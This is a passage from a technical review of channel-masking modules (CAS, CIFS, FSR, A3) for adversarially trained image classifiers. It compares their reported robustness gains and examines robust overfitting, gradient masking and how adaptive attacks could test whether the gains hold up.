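FSR's average is low because it sometimes reduces robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy fell from 23.70% to 22.28% when FSR was added to standard adversarial training, and from 23.96% to 22.16% when it was added to MART. FTA2C reduced it by a similar amount in the same two cases. A3 had the highest robust accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations. EMFF beat it in the other two, both on Tiny ImageNet with the larger network.

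For CAS and CIFS, the verdict depends on the attack. These are the changes that three modules made to the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training:

| Attack | CAS | CIFS | FSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-20 | +0.90 | +2.18 | +2.33 |
| PGD-100 | +1.42 | +1.94 | +2.54 |
| C&W | +2.01 | +0.87 | +1.05 |
| AutoAttack | −0.88 | −0.63 | +1.64 |

All three modules appear to work in the first three rows, but the last row suggests that PGD and C&W missed more adversarial examples in the CAS and CIFS networks than in the plain one. Gonçalves and colleagues don't say whether they aimed any attack at the probes. CAS's score of 48.93% under PGD-100 suggests that they did for CAS, because it scored 88% in the original adaptive tests when the attack ignored the probes.

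### What the table can't settle

A3's designers ran this comparison, which A3 won. They tuned its settings on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, one of the setups in the test, but ran the other modules with settings those modules' designers had chosen for their own experiments.

Some of the figures also look wrong. For WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, all seven of RiFT's results with TRADES match its results with MART to two decimal places. On CIFAR-100, its seven results with standard adversarial training match those with MART. Two separately trained networks would not agree so exactly, so someone probably copied a row by mistake. This doesn't affect the masks directly, but it suggests that nobody checked the tables closely.

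Gonçalves and colleagues don't mention repeated training runs or say whether they tested each network from its last epoch or its best one. In the pruning experiments of Madaan and colleagues, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across runs. If ResNet-18 varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and FSR's gain of 1.64 points could easily be luck.

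The results for CAS and CIFS are harder to put down to luck, because both fell below the plain network in all 18 combinations. An earlier test by Kim and colleagues also found no real benefit. Under AutoAttack, their plain ResNet-18 scored 44.11%, and the networks with CAS and CIFS scored 44.23% and 43.94%. (Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival module too.)

### Robust overfitting

Yan and colleagues measured a 4-point lead for CIFS under PGD-100. That lead disappeared because of when training stopped.

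Adversarial training usually starts with large weight updates and reduces their size in stages. Soon after a reduction, the network starts to fit its attacked training images very closely, learning details of those images and their perturbations that don't carry over to the test set. The training loss keeps falling, but robust accuracy on new images also falls, a problem called robust overfitting.

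In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the plain ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 peaked at 50.64% around epoch 75, when the size of the updates first dropped, and fell to 46.62% by epoch 120. The CIFS network peaked at 51.94% around epoch 90 and finished at 51.23%. The table shows the lead of CIFS over the plain network at the peak and at the end of training.

| Attack | Lead at best epoch | Lead at last epoch |
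| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| PGD-20 | 1.30 | 4.61 |
| C&W | 1.74 | 4.21 |
| PGD-100 | 0.29 | 3.98 |

Under PGD-100, the plain network's steeper fall after its best epoch accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points. On WideResNet-28-10, it accounts for more than the whole lead, because there the plain network was ahead at the best epoch. (For the masked WideResNet at the last epoch, the main text of the CIFS paper gives 48.74% and the appendix 51.51%. The lower figure looks like a ResNet-18 result in the wrong place.)

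Yan and colleagues attribute the reduced overfitting to CIFS deactivating redundant channels. A network with fewer active channels has less capacity to memorise its training images.

Early stopping provides most of this benefit without a mask. It involves attacking a set of held-out images after every epoch and keeping the version of the network that does best on them. This adds no parameters and doesn't slow the finished network. So CIFS is useful because it makes the choice of stopping point matter less, but on CIFAR-10 it hardly improves the robustness of a network stopped at a good point.

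Yan and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to compare networks at the end of training because networks that train for too long are prone to overfitting. Their position has some merit, since choosing the best epoch on the test images inflates the result. The highest of many noisy measurements is partly luck. But this applies to both networks, and choosing the epoch on separate validation images would avoid it.

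CIFS compares better with the plain network on the other datasets. On SVHN, it leads under PGD-100 by 1.7 points at the last epoch and 0.8 at the best epoch. On Fashion-MNIST, with a small ResNet-10 and a much larger perturbation limit of 0.3, the CIFS network does better at its last epoch (65.50%) than the plain network does at its best (63.36%).

### The strength of the plain network

If overfitting inflates the gains, they should be larger where training lasted longer. All four groups that tested CAS on CIFAR-10 lowered the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, but they stopped training at different epochs. The table gives AutoAttack results for ResNet-18. The results from Bai and colleagues and from Yan and colleagues are for the last epoch.

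| Test | Epochs after the last reduction | Plain network | Change with CAS | Change with CIFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues | 110 | 41.90% | +2.84 | – |
| Yan and colleagues | 30 | 44.00% | −1.30 | +2.20 |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 | 44.11% | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 10 | 44.28% | −0.88 | −0.63 |

The plain network was weakest in the test with the longest training, and CAS made its only clear gain there. CIFS gained in the 30-epoch case but not in the 10-epoch ones. Four tests are too few to prove this pattern, and they differ in other ways. Yan and colleagues used a reduced AutoAttack. The last two groups also used a stronger penalty on large weights, which may have reduced overfitting.

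On SVHN, the plain networks differ even more. Each group below trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and attacked it with PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Test | Module | Plain network | With module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | FSR | 40.85% | 43.94% |
| Bai and colleagues | CAS | 42.55% | 51.98% |
| Yan and colleagues | CIFS | 50.35% | 52.02% |

CAS produced the largest gain, 9.4 points, but over a weak baseline. The plain network of Yan and colleagues was almost as robust as the CAS network of Bai and colleagues, and at its best epoch it reached 51.71%. It was also 6.4 points more robust than the FSR network. The groups used different step sizes for the training attack and may have trained for different lengths of time. Whatever the cause, ordinary training choices changed robustness more than any module except CAS did.

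### Combining masks with TRADES, MART and friendly adversarial training

The designers describe their modules as compatible with any kind of adversarial training. To see what that involves, it helps to have the losses. For a clean image x and its attacked version x′, TRADES minimises

CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

where KL measures how far the attacked prediction is from the clean one. If the network gives a cat photo probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and the attack changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the KL term is 0.19. The constant λ sets how much this counts against accuracy on clean images. MART minimises

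BCE(p(x′), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

where BCE is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most likely wrong class. The last factor gives more weight to images that the network finds difficult before any attack. It is 0.2 for the cat photo above and would be 0.7 if the network had given "cat" a probability of only 0.3.

A module with probes needs loss terms for them that match those for the network's final output. Bai and colleagues add these terms to both losses, so with TRADES each CAS probe is also trained to give similar predictions for the clean and attacked image.

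For CIFS, the combination with TRADES went badly. Yan and colleagues report these results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, including friendly adversarial training (FAT), a variant that trains on gradually stronger attacks:

| Training | Clean, no mask | Clean, CIFS | PGD-100, no mask | PGD-100, CIFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AT | 84.56% | 83.86% | 44.72% | 48.70% |
| FAT | 87.16% | 86.35% | 45.35% | 49.52% |
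| TRADES | 83.96% | 85.20% | 48.83% | 43.65% |

Switching the unmasked network from standard adversarial training to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points, slightly more than adding CIFS to standard adversarial training did. Adding CIFS to TRADES lowered robust accuracy by 5.2 points, to below that of the unmasked network with standard adversarial training. Only CIFS combined with FAT beat unmasked TRADES, by 0.7 points under PGD-100 and 2.4 points in clean accuracy.

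Gonçalves and colleagues found no such collapse. In their test, TRADES scored 50.48% under PGD-100 without CIFS and 50.47% with it. Under AutoAttack, though, the network with CIFS scored 1.6 points lower.

Yan and colleagues don't explain the collapse or say how they adapted the TRADES loss to the probes. The collapse may happen because CIFS uses the true label in the mask during training. The KL term compares two predictions for the same image, and if both masks contain the same correct label, the predictions may be more alike than they would be at test time. The loss would then do too little to make the network robust. The rise in clean accuracy fits this explanation, and a different adaptation of the loss could account for the milder result in 2026, but nobody has tested the explanation.

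The results for CAS also conflict. Bai and colleagues reported that CAS raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.80% to 55.99% with TRADES and from 52.67% to 54.37% with MART. In the 2026 comparison, it lowered PGD-20 accuracy by 0.35 points with TRADES and 0.95 points with MART, and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about 2 points with each.

FSR's gains kept their sign but shrank. These are its improvements under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

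| Training | Kim and colleagues | Gonçalves and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AT | +2.30 | +1.64 |
| TRADES | +1.64 | +0.52 |
| MART | +2.28 | +0.28 |

For MART, most of the change again comes from the plain network, which scored 44.27% in the original test and 45.88% in the later one. The FSR network fell by only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues, who designed FSR, measured gains of only 0.5 to 1.0 points with the three kinds of training. They used a combination of FGSM, PGD and C&W, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

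Kim and colleagues found a much larger gain, 13.1 points, against NAttack, the black-box attack that had also made CAS look more robust than it was. The FSR network's accuracy was 52.65% under NAttack, measured on a sample of 1,000 images, but 46.41% under AutoAttack, so the larger gain reflects NAttack's weakness more than FSR's robustness.

### What the modules cost

Gonçalves and colleagues counted parameters and the arithmetic operations needed to classify one CIFAR-10 image. The percentages are increases over the plain network.

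| Module | ResNet-18, parameters | ResNet-18, operations | WideResNet-34-10, parameters | WideResNet-34-10, operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FSR | +11.3% | +3.6% | +3.4% | +1.5% |
| FTA2C | +95.9% | +30.7% | +23.9% | +10.1% |
| A3 | +2.4% | +0.4% | +0.9% | +0.1% |

CAS and CIFS also add few weights and little running time. A linear probe on 512 channels has 5,120 weights for ten classes. Yan and colleagues timed a PGD-20 evaluation on the CIFAR-10 test set at 56 seconds for a CIFS network and 53 seconds for the plain one.

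These counts leave out some of the compute used in training. A3's losses need predictions for the clean image as well as the attacked one, while standard adversarial training needs only the latter. With a 10-step attack, each update takes about 11 passes through the network, so one more pass adds roughly 9%, which is still modest. The extra compute is a serious objection only to FTA2C, because its average gain is 0.1 points.

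### Other ways to gain a few points

The same 2026 tables show what else could have improved the ResNet-18. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and the baseline with standard adversarial training is 44.28%.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add FSR | 45.92% | 1.64 |
| Use TRADES | 46.98% | 2.70 |
| Add A3 | 47.28% | 3.00 |
| Use WideResNet-34-10 | 48.18% | 3.90 |
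| Use TRADES and WideResNet-34-10 | 49.33% | 5.05 |
| Use WideResNet-34-10 and add A3 | 51.62% | 7.34 |

TRADES improves robustness more than every mask except A3. It lowers clean accuracy by 1.0 point but adds nothing to the finished network. The larger network improves robustness more than any mask, but it needs about four times as many parameters and twelve times as many operations. If A3's gain is real, it is very large for the parameters and operations A3 adds.

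More training data seems to improve robustness much more than masks do. CIFS added 2.55 points to the robustness of Yan and colleagues' plain WideResNet-28-10. The WideResNet-28-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard that was trained with additional unlabelled images is 12 points more robust than that plain network. The comparison is rough because the training methods and the versions of AutoAttack differ.

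In April 2026, the strongest unmasked network on that leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-94-16, had 73.71% robust accuracy, 22 points above the best masked network in the 2026 comparison. A3, FSR and the other modules in that comparison were used with networks trained without extra data, which had robust accuracy of around 50% or less. A correction that helps those networks may have little left to correct in a network at 70%. MeanSparse is the only module in this family with results on networks that strong, and its gain disappeared under an adaptive attack.

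## How far can the newest results be trusted?

A3, the channel-rescaling module from 2026, did better under AutoAttack than any other mask in the comparison. It raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 44.28% to 47.28%. About four fifths of this gain remains when you switch the trained module off, so most of it comes from the module's effect on training. The active mask adds about half a percentage point. A3's designers report no attack aimed at it, and neither do the designers of FSR, the module that repairs suspect features, for theirs.

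### Two kinds of attack disagree about A3

Gonçalves and colleagues tested one trained network twice, once with the A3 module active and once with it passing its input through unchanged. The weights outside the module were the same in both tests.

| Attack | Loss it increases | Module off | Module on | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | 57.78% | 62.43% | 4.65 |
| PGD-20 | Cross-entropy | 51.56% | 58.66% | 7.10 |
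| PGD-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.87% | 57.01% | 8.14 |
| C&W, 30 steps | Margin | 51.62% | 52.33% | 0.71 |
| AutoAttack | Several | 46.72% | 47.28% | 0.56 |

The mask seems to add 5 to 8 points against the three cross-entropy attacks, and its apparent benefit grows with the number of steps. It adds less than one point against C&W and AutoAttack.

The mask also reverses which of two attacks is stronger. PGD-100 lowers accuracy more than C&W does in the plain network and with the module off. With the module on, C&W leaves accuracy 4.7 points lower than PGD-100 does, in less than a third of the steps. Accuracy under PGD-20 and AutoAttack differs by 11.4 points with the module on, compared with 4.8 points with it off and in the plain network.

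A ResNet-18 with the module off is an ordinary ResNet-18, so AutoAttack should work as well on it as on any other. That makes its 46.72% the most trustworthy figure in the table, and it is 2.4 points above the plain network. If that improvement isn't luck, it comes from training with A3 and its two extra losses, and the mask could be removed after training without losing it.

### The innocent explanation

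A3 shrinks the channels before the final layer, which tends to make the logits smaller and the network less confident. On clean images, the plain network's average confidence in its correct predictions was 84%, and A3's was 71%. For wrong predictions under PGD-100, the averages were 64% and 44%. Gonçalves and colleagues count the lower confidence as an advantage because the network is less often confidently wrong, but low confidence can also weaken PGD.

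Suppose the correct class has a logit of 4, its closest rival has 3 and eight other classes have 0. The cross-entropy gradient raises each wrong class in proportion to its probability, so 72% of the upward push goes to the rival. Halving all the logits leaves the prediction unchanged but reduces the rival's share to 36%. Most of PGD's upward push then goes to classes that have little chance of winning. C&W raises only the rival, whatever the scale of the logits.

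On this reading, PGD's 58.66% is too high and AutoAttack's 47.28% is about right, because AutoAttack includes a margin-based version of PGD that the scale of the logits doesn't affect. An easy check would be to multiply the logits by a positive constant before computing the loss, which changes no prediction, and see whether PGD gets stronger. Gonçalves and colleagues report no such test.

Whatever the cause, the problem affects their ablations too. Each row below the first changes one part of A3.

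| Version of A3 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 58.66% | 47.28% | 11.4 |
| Hard-threshold mask | 52.23% | 46.83% | 5.4 |
| Linear scaling formula | 51.95% | 46.85% | 5.1 |
| Module after block 1 | 52.12% | 47.02% | 5.1 |
| Ranking loss without cut-off | 52.05% | 46.84% | 5.2 |

Every change to the default version lowers accuracy by more than 6 points under PGD-20 but by less than half a point under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues write that the logarithmic formula significantly outperforms the alternatives, but nearly all of its lead comes from PGD-20, which works badly as an attack on the default version.

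### The worrying explanation

PGD may also fail because A3's mask responds to the image in ways the gradient doesn't reflect. In that case AutoAttack may fail too, though less badly, because it isn't designed to change the mask. The true accuracy with the mask on could then be below 47.28%, and perhaps below the 46.72% measured with it off. This happened to MeanSparse under an adaptive attack.

The hard-threshold version is some evidence against this. Its mask changes in jumps, so an attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to switch a channel. If the same problem stopped PGD in the default version, PGD should do at least as badly here, but the gap between the two attacks is close to normal. This isn't conclusive, because a network may learn to rely less on a mask that it can't train properly.

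The results with TRADES are more reassuring. A3 scores 55.10% under PGD-20 and 49.27% under AutoAttack, a gap of 5.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain network. A3 still improves AutoAttack accuracy by 2.3 points, so its gain doesn't depend on the strange behaviour of PGD. With MART the gap is again large, at 11.8 points.

I would lean towards the innocent explanation for most of the gap, but it leaves the mask's own half point unproven either way.

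### Is A3's mask still random at test time?

Kim and colleagues switch off FSR's Gumbel noise at test time, so an attacker has no noise to average over. Gonçalves and colleagues use the same noise when training A3 but don't say whether it stays on at test time. They report no attack that averages over the noise, and they ran the standard AutoAttack rather than the version for randomised defences.

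If the noise is on, a channel with a score of 1 switches between selected and unselected in 27% of passes, and a gradient from a single pass is unreliable. That would fit the ablations, where the hard-threshold mask has no noise and its gap is close to normal. With the linear formula, noise hardly matters if the selected channels hold about half of the total activation, because every channel then gets nearly the same multiplier whether or not it is selected.

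Noise could make the AutoAttack figure too high or too low. It makes gradients less useful to the attack, but it can also make the network misclassify an image by chance. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one randomised defence that misclassified unperturbed images in 5% to 10% of passes, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. Classifying the test set twice with A3 and counting the predicted labels that change would show whether its mask is random.

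### Three checks that a weak attack can pass

Gonçalves and colleagues ran three checks for gradient masking, based on the 2018 guidelines of Athalye and colleagues. A3 passed all of them:

- Accuracy fell as they increased the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200.
- Accuracy fell as they increased the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 64/255.
- Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, did less damage than the three white-box parts.

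A3's results show that passing the first check proves little. PGD-100 lowers accuracy more than PGD-20, as it should, but accuracy is still almost 10 points higher than under AutoAttack. More steps help an attack that is making some progress, even if its direction is poor.

The second check has a similar weakness, because even a clumsy attack succeeds if it may change the image enough. CAS passed it too.

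The third check can detect gradients so misleading that random search does better than a gradient-based attack, but not a problem that hinders both kinds of attack, such as a mask that neither targets.

Kim, Cho and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (2023) reports the same checks for FSR and adds a test with no perturbation limit, in which accuracy fell to 0%. This test would expose an attack so broken that it fails even without a limit, but an attack that passes may still be weak at 8/255.

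The black-box results of Kim and colleagues also show that the third check can flag the wrong network. NAttack lowered the plain network's accuracy further than AutoAttack did (to 39.55%, against 44.11%), but it was the weaker attack on the FSR network. The check therefore flags the plain network and passes the FSR network, although the likelier explanation is that FSR made NAttack less effective.

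### Testing the attack

Checks like these test for signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes planting adversarial examples in the network and seeing whether the attack finds them.

For each test image, the check samples many slightly perturbed copies from well inside the permitted range and at least one from its edge. It keeps all the network's layers except the last, which it replaces with a new linear layer trained to put the image and its inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another. Every edge copy is then an adversarial example, because it lies within the permitted range and gets a different label from the original. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images. It should also do much better than random sampling with about the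 same number of tries, since otherwise the check was too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it on 11, including k-WTA. In the worst case, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had a bug that let the network's normalisation layers change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored perfectly on the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

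Attacks from AutoAttack's collection also failed the test on two of the defences, even though they had shown that the original claims were far too high. On one of these networks, AutoAttack's improved PGD left 8.16% accuracy and FAB left 0.71%.

The test suits FSR and A3 well. Both work best when placed after the last block, so replacing the final layer leaves the mask in place, and the attack has to find the planted example through the mask. A low score for PGD-20 on A3 would confirm that the 58.66% figure is meaningless, and a high score for AutoAttack would make the 47.28% figure more credible. CAS and CIFS would need an adapted version of the test, because their probes would still predict the ten original classes.

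An evaluation needs a good score to be trusted, but a good score doesn't guarantee that it is sound. One faulty evaluation passed because the attack worked and the mistake was in how its users ran it. They had set it to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's errors.

### Attacks designed for masks

Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against some adaptive attack. Often the designers had reused an attack that worked against an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. For masks, though, a few tests follow from how the modules work.

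An attacker should target the mask's own scores. *LAFEAT*, which introduces an attack guided by a network's internal features, reports that such features are surprisingly easy to attack in some supposedly robust networks, which is a reason to expect weaknesses in the scores too. Against FSR, the attacker could lower the scores of elements that support the right class. Against A3, they could perturb a cat photo until its channel scores match those of a dog photo. Tramèr and colleagues used similar matching to fool defences that detect adversarial examples. The scores are a better target than the multipliers, whose slope is often close to zero. The attacker should also try targeting the scores alone, because in CAS the most damaging attack ignored the final prediction.

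Holding the mask fixed in either of two ways helps locate a problem. The first is to treat the multipliers as constants when computing the attack's gradient, while the network continues to recompute them. If this lowers accuracy more than the ordinary attack does, the gradient through the mask was misleading. The second is to freeze the mask computed from the clean image and attack the rest of the network. If accuracy under attack is 50% with the frozen mask and 47% with the normal one, the attacker gains about 3 points by changing the mask.

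The easiest test is to generate adversarial images with the mask off and classify them with the mask on. Such transfer attacks are often weak, but according to Tramèr and colleagues they can work well if the source network is nearly identical to the target and easier to attack. A network with its mask switched off meets both conditions, and the same approach worked against SAP. Gonçalves and colleagues must already have generated suitable images with AutoAttack when they measured A3's accuracy with the module off. They would only need to classify those images again with the module on, and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both this attack and the direct one.

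If the mask is random, the attacker has to average over the randomness, but Tramèr and colleagues warn that averaging fails if the attack's objective doesn't suit the defence.

Finally, the results need a control: a network trained the same way but without the module. Switching A3 off after training shows what its mask adds at test time, but not whether the module was needed during training. A plain network might also reach 46.72% if its training put extra weight on the classification loss and penalised treating clean and attacked images differently. A fair comparison would train both networks several times from different starting weights and stop them at comparable points.

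### Which modules have faced these tests?

The table covers the three tests that at least one of the four main modules has faced, or doesn't need.

| Test | CAS | CIFS | FSR | A3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on the mask's scores | Yes, fell below the plain network | Yes, stayed above the plain network | Not reported | Not reported |
| Averaging over randomness | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not reported, may be needed |
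| Same training without the mask | Yes, with the probe kept | Not reported | Partly, leaving out one stage at a time | Not reported, only switched off after training |

No one has published results for any of the four modules with a fixed mask, with images computed with the mask off, or with planted adversarial examples. CAS and CIFS appeared before Zimmermann and colleagues proposed planting examples, but FSR and A3 came later.

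The two modules from 2021 have therefore faced a harder test than their successors.
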